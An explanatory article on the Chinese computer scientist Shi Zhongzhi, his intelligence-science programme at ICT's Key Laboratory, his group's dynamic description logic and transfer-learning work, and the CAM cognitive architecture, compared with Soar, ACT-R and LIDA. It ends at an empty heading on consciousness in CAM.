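# Shi Zhongzhi, Intelligence Science and the Key Laboratory of Intelligent Information Processing in Beijing

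## Who is Shi Zhongzhi, and what is the laboratory he worked in?

Shi Zhongzhi (史忠植) is a Chinese computer scientist and a professor at the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. Most of his several hundred papers deal with machine learning and data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data. He has also argued for decades for a new discipline he calls intelligence science.

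Shi uses "intelligence science" to mean the joint study of intelligence through brain science, cognitive science and artificial intelligence. Brain scientists look for the mechanisms of natural intelligence in nerve cells and their circuits, cognitive scientists study mental activity such as perception, memory and thought, and AI researchers try to reproduce such abilities in machines. Shi holds that AI will not reach the human level unless its researchers work with those in the other two fields. His fullest account is the book *Mind Computation* (2017), which covers memory, consciousness, vision, motor control, language and learning. The book centres on CAM (Consciousness And Memory), his group's design for a complete thinking system.

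### The institute, the Key Laboratory and Shi's group

Shi's professional address contains three bodies, one inside another, and they are easy to confuse.

The laboratory is part of the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT), which opened in 1956 as China's first institution devoted to computing research. ICT's engineers completed the country's first general-purpose electronic computer, the 103, in 1958. The computer maker Lenovo and the chip designer Loongson both began as ICT spin-offs. The institute lists microprocessors, computer systems, networks and data science among its research divisions, so AI is only part of its work.

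The Key Laboratory of Intelligent Information Processing is part of ICT and contains research groups with their own leaders and subjects. One of them, the ICT/CAS NLP Group, works on machine translation and on dialogue between people and computers. In 2019 it won the best long paper award at ACL, the leading conference on language processing. Another, the Visual Information Processing and Learning group (VIPL), has more than 20 research fellows and more than 80 graduate students.

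The innermost body is the Intelligence Science Laboratory, Shi's own group. An undated author note from MECS Press, a journal publisher, lists him as the laboratory's director.

The early history of the Key Laboratory is harder to establish, because its groups' pages and its publication list give no founding date or succession of directors. VIPL dates its own founding to 1997, under the computer scientist Gao Wen, but the group may be older or younger than the laboratory it now belongs to. The only director named on these pages is Shan Shiguang, a computer vision researcher from VIPL. The entry *Zhongzhi Shi* in the computer science bibliography dblp lists the Key Laboratory as Shi's affiliation but gives no position there. Shi directed a group inside the laboratory, but neither dblp nor MECS Press lists him as having directed the whole laboratory.

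The laboratory's work is much clearer, because a website of the Institute of Computing Technology lists its publications for 2012. The list has 102 numbered entries, a few of them repeats. Liu Qun is an author of twenty-one, which deal with machine translation and the processing of Chinese text. Shan is an author of five, four of which deal with how faces age, how to recognise them from sets of images or from different angles, and how to locate their features. A bioinformatics group published a paper in *Nature Methods* on identifying cross-linked peptides and helped to maintain a database of RNA molecules that do not code for proteins. Two entries are articles on a very different subject, applied game theory, and one of them describes a system that the United States Coast Guard used to allocate its security resources.

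Shi's name is on 47 of the 102 entries, or 43 without repeats, so his work was the largest strand in the laboratory by volume in 2012. Intelligence science was one strand among several in the Key Laboratory, and a fairly small part even of Shi's own output that year. Most of the 43 are about sorting and clustering documents, labelling images, running data-mining algorithms in parallel across many machines, or "particle swarm" optimisation, a search method loosely modelled on flocks of birds. Three present logics in which a program can reason about concepts and actions, the subject of his group's work on dynamic description logic. Judging by the titles, only a handful deal directly with the brain or the mind, and no title mentions CAM. Of that handful, one is about whether simple model neurons could serve as the basis for brain-like computers, and two present models of object recognition based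 on the psychological problem of how the brain binds separate features into one object.

### Shi's career

Shi graduated in computer science from the Graduate School of the University of Science and Technology of China in 1968, according to an author note from MECS Press. The note also lists him as vice president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), executive president of the Chinese Neural Network Council, and chair of Working Group 12.2 of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), a worldwide umbrella body for national computing societies. A shorter author note, The Portobello Bookshop's *Zhongzhi Shi*, adds that he is a Fellow of the China Computer Federation, which is an honour rather than an office. Neither note mentions a post in the federation or any prizes.

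Colleagues abroad seem to have known him first as a data-mining researcher. In December 2011 the newsletter of SIGKDD, the international society for that field, published a special issue called "A Conversation with Chinese KDD Leaders", which included the two-page *A conversation with Professor Zhongzhi Shi* (2011). SIGKDD's *Welcome to KDD-2012* (2012) announced the issue to people coming to its conference in Beijing in summer 2012. He also co-edited the proceedings of IFIP's conference on Intelligent Information Processing every two years from 2014 to 2024. That series shares its name with the Key Laboratory and is older than the conference on intelligence science, having reached its seventh meeting by 2012.

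Counts of his publications vary by source. MECS Press credits him with 11 monographs, 12 books and more than 400 papers, while the Portobello Bookshop's note credits him with 18 books and over 500 papers. The CSAuthors database, on its page *Zhongzhi Shi*, counts at least 404 papers between 1983 and 2026. dblp lists a similar total of 402, made up of 122 journal articles and 280 conference papers.

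Much of the gap probably comes from articles in Chinese-language journals. The Key Laboratory's list for 2012 contains twelve such articles by Shi, including a two-part paper in a military medical journal on software to help surgeons treat war wounds to the jaw and face. CSAuthors lists none of the twelve under 2012. At that rate, eight years of missing articles would account for the difference between 404 and 500. Either way, most of the work is collaborative. The most recent paper, from 2026, is on particle swarms again, and Shi is the last of its six authors.

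### How intelligence science became a discipline in China

Shi and others built the institutions of intelligence science, and they did not all mean the same thing by the name. The main account of this history in English is a short conference paper by Zhao Chuan, who works at Chengdu University of Technology in a laboratory with the same English name as Shi's group. *The Leap from Artificial Science to Intelligence Science* (Zhao, 2022) begins in 1979, when Qian Xuesen, the engineer who led China's missile programme, published his proposal for "noetic science", a science of thinking. The next date it gives is 2003, when CAAI took up intelligence science.

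It is unclear exactly what CAAI did in 2003. Zhao writes in one place that the association founded the science, in another that it published it, and in a third that it first introduced the concept. The references for the claim are a 2009 volume of Qian's talks and a 1992 book, which is too early to document a 2003 event. Zhao is also not a detached historian of these events, having proposed the conference series to CAAI's president.

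Other evidence does place the name in those years, though slightly earlier. According to Peking University's *Dean's Message*, the university's department in the subject was the first and dates from 2002. *Establishment and Development of the Speciality of Intelligent Science and Technology* (Liu, Wang and Yin, 2003), co-written by a member of that department, called for "intelligence science and technology" to join the top tier of China's official classification of academic subjects. It proposed subdivisions and an undergraduate curriculum, and argued that employers would want the graduates. Its case for a degree programme rested on trends in information technology and the job market, whereas Shi argues for research on the grounds that AI needs the study of the brain.

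Zhao reports that 194 Chinese universities have departments of intelligence science and technology or offer related courses, but gives no source or breakdown. Even if the figure is right, it covers teaching under a broad label, and a university can offer such a course without adopting anything from Shi's programme.

Shi published a Chinese textbook on intelligence science with Tsinghua University's press in 2006 and an English one, *Intelligence Science*, in 2012. The English book belongs to a World Scientific series also called Intelligence Science. Shi wrote the first five volumes of the series, three of which are successive editions of one textbook, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

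The International Conference on Intelligence Science (ICIS) gave the subject a regular meeting. Zhao suggested it to CAAI's president, Zhong Yixin, in 2015, arguing that the new field needed theorists as much as physics does. The first meeting was held in Chengdu in autumn 2016 and had 22 invited speakers. Zhong was general chair and Shi was programme chair. From the second meeting on, the proceedings carry the name of IFIP's AI committee, Technical Committee 12. Shi is the first-named editor of every volume that dblp lists.

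| Meeting | Place | Date | Shi's fellow editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Shanghai | October 2017 | Ben Goertzel, Jiali Feng |
| Third | Beijing | November 2018 | Cyriel Pennartz, Tiejun Huang |
| Fourth | Durgapur, India (held online) | February 2021 | Mihir Chakraborty, Samarjit Kar |
| Fifth | Xi'an | October 2022 | Yaochu Jin, Xiangrong Zhang |
| Sixth | Nanjing | October 2024 | Michael Witbrock, Qi Tian |

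Some of these names reflect the mixture Shi wanted. Goertzel is an AI researcher who did much to popularise the term artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the broad range of problems people can. Pennartz is a neuroscientist who studies consciousness. Apart from the pandemic delay, the meetings have been held in even-numbered years since 2018, so a seventh would fall in 2026. However, dblp's list of the volumes Shi edited ends with Nanjing.

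The conferences brought together people with very different ideas of the subject. Zhao sees intelligence science as a continuation of a long tradition of Eastern thought and as the counterpart of physics, studying the inner world as physics studies the outer one. Zhao takes one definition of intelligence, the ability to tell right from wrong, from a dictionary of Buddhism, and cites Shi's 2006 textbook when conceding that no unified formal definition exists. Zhao's "phase theorem", which had a workshop at the third ICIS, describes how an object's meaning is put together from its aspects in different fields. The 2022 paper presents it through definitions and some notation, but states no theorem and gives no proof. It is very different from the logics and learning algorithms that Shi's group published.

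Shi does not seem to have thought the foundations were in place. According to Zhao, Shi, as programme chair of the fourth conference, concluded from the first that the basic theory of intelligence science urgently needed to be built. By then, nearly two decades had passed since Peking University opened its department.

### The Key Laboratory under Shan Shiguang

Shan joined ICT in 2002, received his doctorate there in 2004 and became a full professor in 2010. An older version of his staff page, VIPL's *山世光*, from about 2021, already lists him as director of the Key Laboratory. A newer version, VIPL's *山世光*, with figures from March 2025, still lists him as director. The older page calls the laboratory a key laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while the newer one calls it a key laboratory of ICT. VIPL does not explain the difference, which could reflect a change of status or just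 a looser way of writing the name.

The newer page also lists a second post for Shan, as deputy director of the national key laboratory on the safety of intelligent algorithms (智能算法安全全国重点实验室). AI safety is now one of his five lines of research, and it covers testing models for faults and repairing them, detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), aligning models with human values, and monitoring and governing misuse. None of this was on the older page, which listed his subjects as machine learning, face recognition and the detection of objects in images. The Key Laboratory's present tie to AI safety is therefore through its director, and it looks recent. VIPL does not connect the safety laboratory with Shi or with intelligence science, and Shan came to the topic from computer vision.

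Shan shares one of Shi's interests, brain science. The older page lists it among his personal interests, saying that he follows brain science and cognitive neuroscience closely and is keen to discuss how biological vision could inform computer vision. The newer page lists brain science, along with agriculture and the life sciences, as a field to which he wants to apply AI. Shi's programme mainly does the reverse, using the study of the brain to design machines.

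## How did Shi's group represent knowledge and study learning?

Shi's group represented knowledge by writing definitions and facts in a formal language from which a program can draw conclusions, an approach called knowledge engineering. To study learning, the group mostly developed statistical methods that find patterns in large collections of documents. A 2012 design combined both lines of work in a program that looks up the causes of its own learning failures in a store of written knowledge.

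### Description logic and the problem of change

A description logic is a formal language for defining concepts and recording facts. Its vocabulary consists of concepts (classes such as `book`), roles (relations between two things, such as `bought`) and names for individuals (such as `Tom`). A writer builds larger concepts out of smaller ones:

`customer ≡ person ⊓ ∃holds.creditCard`

This means that a customer is a person who holds a credit card. If a program has the facts that Tom is a person, that he holds Mastercard and that Mastercard is a credit card, it can conclude that Tom is a customer, although nobody entered that fact.

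Description logics limit what a writer can express to keep reasoning decidable, meaning that some procedure always stops with the correct yes-or-no answer. Full first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, has no such procedure. Decidability made description logics attractive for the Semantic Web, a plan to describe web pages and online services in a form that programs can reason about. OWL, the web's standard language for such descriptions, is based on description logics.

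However, an ordinary description logic describes only one state of the world. A program cannot use the definition of a customer and a list of stock to work out what happens to the stock when Tom buys a book. This was a serious gap for the Semantic Web, whose supporters wanted programs to find online services and chain them together. To do that, a program mainly needs to know what each service changes.

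Shi, Dong and colleagues (2005) argued in *A logical foundation for the semantic Web* that description logic alone was an insufficient foundation for the Semantic Web. They proposed dynamic description logic (DDL), which added a way to describe actions while keeping the reasoning decidable. The logicians Frank Wolter and Michael Zakharyaschev had already published a different "dynamic description logic" in 2000.

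Chang Liang, then at ICT, developed the idea further with Shi. In 2007 they and colleagues presented a version called D-ALCO@, with a decision procedure. The fullest account is *A Family of Dynamic Description Logics for Representing and Reasoning About Actions* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2010), a 52-page article that reached print in 2012. It covers eight logics of increasing expressive power and proves that its procedure works for all of them.

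### Buying a book, step by step

Chang and colleagues illustrate the logic with an online shop that has two customers, Tom and Jack, and sells three books and two CDs. In DDL an atomic action is a pair of sets. The first set contains the preconditions, which must hold before the action, and the second contains the effects, which hold after it. Here is Tom's purchase of *King Lear*, in slightly simplified notation:

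`buyBook(Tom, KingLear) ≡`
`( {customer(Tom), book(KingLear), instore(KingLear)},`
`{¬instore(KingLear), bought(Tom, KingLear)} )`

The sign `¬` means "not". The shop's knowledge also includes the rule `bought ⊑ has`, which means that anyone who has bought a thing has it. The purchase then changes the state as follows.

| Fact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `customer(Tom)` | true | true |
| `book(KingLear)` | true | true |
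| `instore(KingLear)` | true | false |
| `bought(Tom, KingLear)` | unknown | true |
| `has(Tom, KingLear)` | unknown | true |
| `instore(GrimmsFairyTales)` | true | true |

The fairy tales stay in stock because an action changes only what its effects require, a principle called minimal change. Without it, a description of buying a book would have to list everything the purchase leaves unchanged. The "unknown" entries reflect the open-world assumption of description logics, under which a missing fact may be true or false.

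Two kinds of formula connect actions with facts. `[π]φ` means that φ is true after every possible run of the action π, and `⟨π⟩φ` means that φ is true after at least one possible run. For example, `[buyBook(Tom, KingLear)] has(Tom, KingLear)` means that Tom has the book after he buys it.

Writers can combine atomic actions into compound ones with four constructions, which Chang and colleagues took from propositional dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about computer programs:

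- `π ; π′` means doing π and then π′.
- `π ∪ π′` means doing one or the other.
- `φ?` means checking that φ is true and going on only if it is.
- `π∗` means repeating π any number of times, including zero.

These are enough to express the usual programming control structures. "If ψ then π, else π′" becomes `(ψ? ; π) ∪ ((¬ψ)? ; π′)`, and "while ψ, do π" becomes `(ψ? ; π)∗ ; (¬ψ)?`. One compound service in the shop checks that Tom is a VIP customer and then sells him a Harry Potter book, first ordering it from the publisher if it is out of stock.

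### What a program can decide

Given the definitions, the actions and the present facts, a program can answer three questions about any action, simple or compound.

| Question | Formal test | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Could the action ever happen? (realizability) | `⟨π⟩true` can be true in some state | Tom buys *King Lear* and then Jack buys it: no. If Tom returns it in between: yes. |
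| Can it certainly go ahead now? (executability) | The present facts guarantee `⟨π⟩true` | Tom buys the Schubert CD: no. Either Tom buys it or the shop orders it: yes. |
| Will it bring about ψ? (projection) | The present facts guarantee `[π]ψ` | Tom is a VIP after buying the Backstreet Boys CD, Grimm's fairy tales and *King Lear*: yes. |

The Schubert answers come from the open-world assumption. The starting facts don't specify whether the CD is in stock. If it is, Tom can buy it, and if it is not, the shop can order it, so one of the two actions is always possible even though neither is certain to be. For this test, the authors also assume that an action can run whenever its preconditions hold.

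A VIP is a customer who has bought at least three CDs or books. To conclude that a customer is a VIP, a program has to keep track of the effects of three purchases and then count them. The effects of returning an item include `¬has`, so by the rule `bought ⊑ has` the item no longer counts as bought.

A program that checks a plan must test both executability and projection, because `[π]ψ` is true of any action that cannot run. Such an action has no runs that could fail to produce ψ. Checking a plan is easier than finding one, and Chang and colleagues left planning to future work.

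All three questions reduce to whether a given formula can be true. The algorithm tries to construct a situation in which the formula is true, branching wherever there is a choice. It discards any branch that contains both a fact and its negation, or that repeats an action forever without reaching the required result. It translates claims about later states into claims about the starting state. For example, "in store" after Tom's purchase becomes `instore ⊓ ¬{KingLear}` ("in store and not *King Lear*") before it. An ordinary description logic program can then check the starting state for contradictions.

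### The results and their price

Chang and colleagues prove that this algorithm always stops and gives the right answer. They also prove that for the four logics without inverse roles (which turn "bought" into "was bought by"), it needs at most exponential space, meaning its memory use can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For the other four, the upper bound is higher, at nondeterministic doubly exponential time. Checking a single fixed state in the first four logics takes only polynomial space.

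The extra computation comes from the number of states that actions can produce. If the effects involve *e* different facts, the algorithm may have to consider up to 2^*e* combinations, or about a billion when *e* is 30. These are upper bounds, and the article does not prove that every method needs this much computation. It also gives no implementation or running times, so it shows that the algorithm will eventually produce an answer, but not that it will do so in a useful time.

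The proofs depend on several restrictions:

- **Definitions:** They must not be circular.
- **Effects:** An action can change only basic concepts and roles. No action can simply declare Tom a VIP; it has to change what he has bought.
- **Individuals:** The set of individuals stays the same in every state, so an action cannot bring a new one into existence. Different names must also refer to different individuals.
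- **Concepts:** Actions cannot appear inside the definition of a concept.

The last restriction ruled out actions in concepts, which earlier versions had allowed. In Wolter and Zakharyaschev's logic, for example, one can define an "easily cured child" as a child with angina whom some course of honey or aspirin would cure. The 2007 version of DDL also allowed actions in concepts.

The article improves on earlier work by adding compound actions. The logician Franz Baader and colleagues had already described actions by preconditions and effects within description logic, and had shown that reasoning about them was decidable, but only for fixed sequences. Chang and colleagues added choices, tests and loops. They also kept Baader's conditional effects, as when a shop sells a book if it is in stock and otherwise notifies the customer. An action with many such conditions expands into exponentially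 many simple ones, but Chang and colleagues show that this does not raise the upper bounds on the complexity of reasoning.

Other papers extended or applied DDL. In *decidable temporal dynamic description logic*, Chang, Shi and colleagues (2011) added branching time, in which a state can have several possible futures. They did this by treating each step in time as the execution of an atomic action. *Semantic Web Service Matching Based on Dynamic Description Logic* describes both a customer's request and the available services as actions, so that a program can compare them. The 2005 paper had argued that description logic was an insufficient foundation for the Semantic Web. *A Distributed Dynamic Description Logic* argues the same about DDL and proposes a distributed version.

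### Transfer learning

People write the definitions and actions by hand in all of this work. The group's learning research, which made up much more of its output in 2012, dealt with programs that learn from examples. One recurring problem was how to sort documents of a new kind when the only labelled examples are of an older kind. Transfer learning addresses this problem by using what a program learned on one kind of data (the source) to do better on another (the target).

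Shi, Zhang and Zhuang, in *Improving Transfer Learning by Introspective Reasoner* (2012), deal with the case where the task is the same in both domains but only the source has labels. Normally, a learning program chooses its settings θ so as to make its total error on labelled examples as small as possible. Here that would fit the program to the wrong documents. The standard remedy, which the paper takes from a survey by Sinno Pan and Yang Qiang, is to give each source example its own weight:

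`minimise the sum over i of [P_T(x_i) / P_S(x_i)] · loss(x_i, y_i, θ)`

Here `x_i` is a document, `y_i` is its label, and `P_S` and `P_T` are the probabilities of such a document in the source and in the target. Suppose short messages make up 20% of the source and 60% of the target. Each short source message then counts three times as much, and each longer one counts half as much. Computing the weights requires no target labels, because they depend only on how common each kind of document is. Some methods estimate the ratio `P_T/P_S` directly, which is easier than estimating the two probabilities separately when data are scarce.

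The formula works only if a document would get the same label in both domains, which it doesn't always. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering. A program that learned from film reviews would misread the word in car reviews, whatever the weights. Researchers call it negative transfer when using the source domain makes a program worse at the target task.

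Zhuang Fuzhen, a member of Shi's group, worked on several other approaches. In 2010 he, Shi and others published a method that learns from several source domains at once and encourages the resulting classifiers to agree on the target documents. Other researchers had looked for groups of related words, which can carry over between domains even where single words do not. In *Concept Learning for Cross-Domain Text Classification* (2013), Zhuang, Luo and colleagues pointed out that such methods assumed the two domains shared all their groups. They separated the shared groups from those specific to one domain, which addresses one cause of negative transfer.

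### A program that examines its own failures

Shi, Zhang and Zhuang took a different approach to the same problem, borrowing introspection from psychology, where researchers once studied the mind through people's reports of their own experience. In AI, introspective learning means that a program keeps a description of its own reasoning and uses it to find what went wrong. Earlier researchers had applied this mainly to case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a problem by adapting the solution to a similar one.

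The proposed design has four parts, all of which draw on stores of written knowledge:

1. **Monitoring** records which source data the program retrieved, how it ranked them and how it applied them to the target.
2. **Quality assessment** compares the program's answer with the user's final answer and rates it positive or negative.
3. **Blame assignment** starts after a negative rating and searches the stored knowledge for a cause that fits the differences.
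4. **Solution generation** proposes changes to the source data for future attempts.

A table of failures illustrates what the stored knowledge would contain. Only one of its four entries is negative transfer, which is explained as "source domain selection". From that explanation, a program could determine that it had chosen a bad source, but not how to recognise a better one.

A deeper problem is that quality assessment detects failure by comparing the program's answer with a correct answer from the user, although the method is meant for cases without labels in the target domain. The user's answers may arrive later and help with the next task, but they cannot prevent the first failure. A wrong answer from the program is also poor evidence of negative transfer, because the program might have done as badly, or worse, without the source.

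The paper reports no experiment that could settle these doubts. It has no dataset, no comparison with another method and no measured improvement. It proposes joining the group's two strands of work but does not join them.

Developers now usually handle transfer differently, by training one large model on a very broad range of data and then adapting it to a task with further training or just with instructions and examples in a prompt.

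### From the papers to the books

Shi also wrote textbooks, including *Principles of Machine Learning* and *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The second has had three English editions, which suggests steady demand but does not show how widely universities teach from it.

The group's research is easier to trace in World Scientific's *Mind Computation*, which first appeared in Chinese in 2015. One chapter covers introspective learning, reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and deep learning (learning with many-layered neural networks). Much earlier in the book, the chapter on memory uses DDL as a notation to describe how memory works in CAM.

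The book's version of DDL improves on the article's in part by allowing variables in actions. The article needs 25 separate actions for its small shop (ten purchases, ten returns and five orders from the publisher). In the book's notation, five general actions such as `buyBook(x, y)` would be enough.

The other change causes trouble because, in the book's reasoning procedure, carrying out an action deletes all its preconditions from the list of known facts and then adds its effects. This is right for `instore(KingLear)`, since *King Lear* has left the shop. But `book(KingLear)` is also a precondition, so the sale deletes the fact that *King Lear* is a book. The program then cannot show that Tom can return it, because returning a book has the same precondition. Repeating `book(KingLear)` among the effects of the purchase avoids this, but the repetition is unnecessary under the article's principle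 of minimal change.

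## How does CAM, Shi's model of the mind, work?

A mind model is a design for a whole thinking system, including what memories it has, how it perceives, how it forms goals and how it chooses what to do next. Most researchers call this a cognitive architecture, and CAM is one of many. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, put the total at around three hundred. Psychologists build them to test whether a proposed mechanism produces human behaviour, while AI researchers want to make perception, memory, planning and language work together in one program.

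Shi's purpose is mainly the second. In a 2011 conference abstract, *AGI Research Progress in the Intelligence Science Laboratory*, he says mind modelling aims to produce machines with "the same intellectual capacity as humans". In World Scientific's *Mind Computation*, he compares a mind to a computer, since both have memories, a control unit, input and output. He says a mind differs in that its knowledge is interconnected and grows through learning, while the architecture underneath hardly changes. CAM is a proposal for that architecture. The group had published a paper on it by 2010, and CAM still appears beside two older architectures, Soar and ACT-R, in *Mind model*, a chapter of one of Shi's later books.

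### What a mind model should be able to do

Shi sets twelve criteria for a mind model, adapted from thirteen that Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, published in 1990. Four concern action. The system should be flexible enough to carry out, in principle, any computation. It should also act in real time, choose what serves its needs, and cope when the world changes unexpectedly. The real-time requirement applies to learning too, because a skill that takes a lifetime to learn is of little use.

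Three more criteria concern knowledge and language. The system should find the relevant part of a very large store of knowledge in a reasonable time, combine what it finds by inference and analogy, and understand ordinary language well enough to read a text and answer questions about it. Consciousness is a separate criterion. The remaining four concern whether the model can account for learning, a child's development, human evolution and the workings of the brain.

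Some of these criteria are much easier to test than others. For learning, *Mind Computation* has a checklist of the kinds people are capable of, including learning facts, events and skills. For evolution, Shi concedes that there is little evidence to test a theory against. For the brain, he wants each part of the model matched to a brain structure, with proof that the structure does that part's job, but he admits that neuroscience cannot yet supply this. He suggests how to assess each criterion but does not score CAM, and a few of CAM's rules fit the criteria badly.

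### The memories

CAM has ten modules. The vision and hearing modules feed a third, the perception buffer, which holds raw sights and sounds for tens to hundreds of milliseconds and loses whatever the system does not notice. Three more modules are memories, and the other four handle consciousness, high-level functions, action selection and response output.

Long-term memory has three parts:

- **Semantic memory** contains general knowledge, arranged as a tree of concepts with their attributes. If a canary is a bird and a bird is an animal, the system can infer that a canary is an animal.
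- **Episodic memory** contains events. It stores each one twice, as a logical description and as a record closer to what the system perceived. Shi's example is an episode that involves the film *Waterloo Bridge*, a man and a woman in a blue skirt.
- **Procedural memory** contains skills, written as actions with preconditions and effects. The format also lets a writer mark facts that an action leaves undetermined.

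All three use DDL, the group's language for facts and actions. *Cognitive memory systems in consciousness and memory model* (Shi, Wang and Yang, 2014) extends DDL to working memory, so one reasoning program can, in principle, draw on every store. But using DDL also makes recall rigid, because CAM recalls an episode only when its description logically implies the cue. The cue "a woman in a blue skirt" would retrieve the film episode, but "a woman in a green skirt" would not. A person who misremembered the colour might well recall the evening anyway.

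Short-term memory holds beliefs, goals and intentions, a scheme that Shi takes from research on software agents. A belief base contains definitions of concepts, general facts that keep the base consistent, and the current state of the world, which changes all the time. A goal is either to keep something as it is or to achieve something new. An intention is a goal that the system has chosen to pursue now, and a planner breaks it into smaller goals and then into a sequence of actions.

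CAM's working memory has the four parts of the psychologist Alan Baddeley's model. A visuospatial sketchpad holds images and positions, a phonological loop holds sounds and words, and an episodic buffer joins the two into scenes or stories. A central executive directs attention among them and connects them to long-term memory.

CAM uses "short-term memory" and "working memory" in ways that are confusing for anyone who knows the terms from psychology. In psychology, short-term memory is a small store that loses its contents within about half a minute unless the person repeats them, and working memory is the system that holds such material while the person thinks with it. The two overlap so much that many researchers use "working memory" for both. Shi's 2011 abstract separates them by content, with working memory storing data from sensors such as cameras and GPS, and short-term memory storing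 beliefs about the current world and the system's goals. Psychologists would call a store of raw sensor data sensory memory. CAM's short-term memory also need not be short, since an intention to deliver a parcel has to last as long as the delivery. The arrangement makes more sense as computing, and Shi likens working, short-term and long-term memory to a computer's cache, main memory and auxiliary storage.

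The high-level functions are now learning, memory, language, thinking, decision-making and emotion. In 2011 they were object recognition, event detection and the execution of actions, which are much closer to what an engineer would program.

### The consciousness subsystem

Six modules make up the consciousness subsystem: awareness, attention, a global workspace, motivation, metacognition and introspective learning.

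**Awareness** turns sensor readings into events by subtracting the earlier reading from the later one. If a distance sensor reads 300 cm and then 80 cm, the event is −220. When a reading first appears, the event is its full value, and when a reading vanishes, the event is the negative of its earlier value. Each event records a change in only one reading.

**Attention** selects the events that matter. It first measures how new an event is by comparing it with past experience, using a self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups similar inputs without labels. It then uses this novelty to calculate how interesting the event is, giving the highest values to events that are neither very familiar nor completely strange. The system attends to events above a threshold and drops the rest. This rule is sensible for exploring but risky for safety, because a robot could ignore a pillar it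 passes every day, even though hitting it would do as much damage as hitting a new one.

**The global workspace** comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars, who compared consciousness to a theatre in which a spotlight picks out one part of the stage. Many specialised processes run in parallel and compete, and the workspace broadcasts the winner's information to all of them. In CAM the winner is the most prominent, relevant, important and urgent item. The workspace also has a model of the current situation, a scratch area for building new structures and a queue of recent broadcasts, which lets the system reason about time.

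**Motivation** turns needs into goals. *Mind Computation* defines a motivation as

`{N, G, I}`

where `N` stands for needs, `G` for the goal and `I` for the intensity of the motivation. A rule that activates a motivation has the form

`R = (P, D, Strength(P|D))`

where `P` is the conditions, `D` is a set of actions and `Strength(P|D)` is a number from 0 to 1. The notation resembles a conditional probability, but Shi does not say how to calculate it. He had animal robots in mind, meaning live animals linked to computers, and lists three needs for them: to perceive the surroundings, to adapt to them, and to cooperate, with a reward when brain and machine act together. A designer can supply goals in advance, but the system can also generate its own. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Motivation Learning in Mind Model CAM*, proposed an algorithm for this and tried it on a simulated rat.

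**Metacognition** monitors the system's own thinking and changes its strategy when progress is poor. **Introspective learning** searches a store of written knowledge for the causes of failures, much as in the group's 2012 design for transfer learning.

### One event, step by step

CAM repeats a cycle of three phases. In the perception phase, the system uses its sensory input and the contents of working memory as cues to retrieve related facts and episodes. In the motivation phase, it works out its current needs and records them as a goal with subgoals. In the action planning phase, it selects suitable actions from a library and combines them into a plan.

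The following example is not from Shi's work. A robot is carrying a parcel along a corridor to room 12 when it comes to a large box.

| Stage | Working memory | Short-term memory | Long-term memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | An empty corridor | Belief: the corridor is clear. Intention: drive straight to room 12 | A map of the building |
| Perception | A brown shape 80 cm ahead and the event −220 | New belief: a box is blocking the way | The concept "box", and an episode in which the robot passed one on the left |
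| Motivation | The box, now broadcast from the global workspace | New subgoals: get past the box, then go on to room 12 | No change |
| Action planning | A gap to the left of the box | Intention: pass on the left. Plan: turn left, drive forward, turn right | The actions "turn" and "drive", with their preconditions |
| After | An empty corridor | Belief: the corridor is clear. Intention: drive to room 12 | A new episode of passing a box |

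During planning, the reasoning program checks that each action's preconditions will hold when its turn comes. If there were no gap on the left, "drive forward" would fail the check and the planner would have to try something else. If the robot scraped the box, the introspective module would look for the reason afterwards.

The example works only because getting past the box is part of making the delivery. CAM's scheduler does not interrupt one goal to carry out another. If a person had collapsed in the corridor, helping them would have been a separate goal that had to wait until the parcel arrived. That is hard to reconcile with the criterion of coping with unexpected change. The design is also inconsistent, because Shi names interruption among the factors that shape motivation.

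Another difficulty is that Shi gives no duration for the cycle and no time limit on planning, although the known procedures for reasoning in DDL can need exponentially growing memory in the worst case. One hard plan could therefore delay the next round of perception, and a robot in a busy corridor has to perceive its surroundings without such delays.

### CAM beside Soar, ACT-R and LIDA

ACT-R, by the psychologist John Anderson, keeps facts in a declarative memory and skills in a procedural memory of if-then rules. With practice it turns facts into rules, as a learner driver gradually stops having to recall each instruction. Soar, which Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom introduced in 1987, treats every task as a search for operators that lead from the current state to the desired one. In Shi's account, its rules vote on what to do next, with a vote in favour adding a point, a vote against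 subtracting one, and a veto removing the option. Soar can treat a difficulty as a subgoal, solve it and save the solution as a new rule. CAM's account of procedural memory has no comparable way to turn experience into new skills.

LIDA, by Stan Franklin and colleagues, is the model closest to CAM. *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* (Franklin, 2005) had already described an earlier version of LIDA that combined a cycle of sensing, selecting and acting with Baars's workspace. Shi's description of the inside of CAM's workspace matches his description of LIDA's almost part for part. LIDA's cycle has three phases, which are understanding, attention and action selection. CAM's cycle is similar, but its second phase is motivation.

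Much of the rest of CAM also comes from earlier work. The beliefs and intentions come from agent research, the parts of working memory come from Baddeley, and the idea of retrieving past episodes as cases comes from Soar. CAM's most distinctive additions are its use of DDL in all the memories and its module for diagnosing failures. Its emphasis on motivation was less unusual, since Shi describes Clarion, an architecture from 1997, as having modules for both motivation and metacognition. LIDA has since gained a motivation system based on feelings, described in *Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents* (2020).

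CAM can be compared with the Common Model of Cognition, an attempt by builders of cognitive architectures to write down what they agree a humanlike mind needs. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2025) describe the model's current form in *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition*. Working memory is the hub, with a long-term memory for skills, another for knowledge, and modules for perception and movement. A cycle of about 50 milliseconds drives behaviour. CAM has all the main parts, but it divides the hub's work among working memory, short-term memory and the workspace.

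CAM and the Common Model differ most over planning. In the Common Model, a plan emerges from a long series of short cycles without a separate planning module, so the system can take in new information between steps. CAM puts planning inside each cycle. CAM also includes emotion and metacognition, on which the Common Model's developers have not yet reached a consensus. The Common Model grew out of the architectures Soar, ACT-R and Sigma and deliberately leaves out disputed features, so their absence does not mean CAM is wrong to include them.

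### What "consciousness" means in CAM

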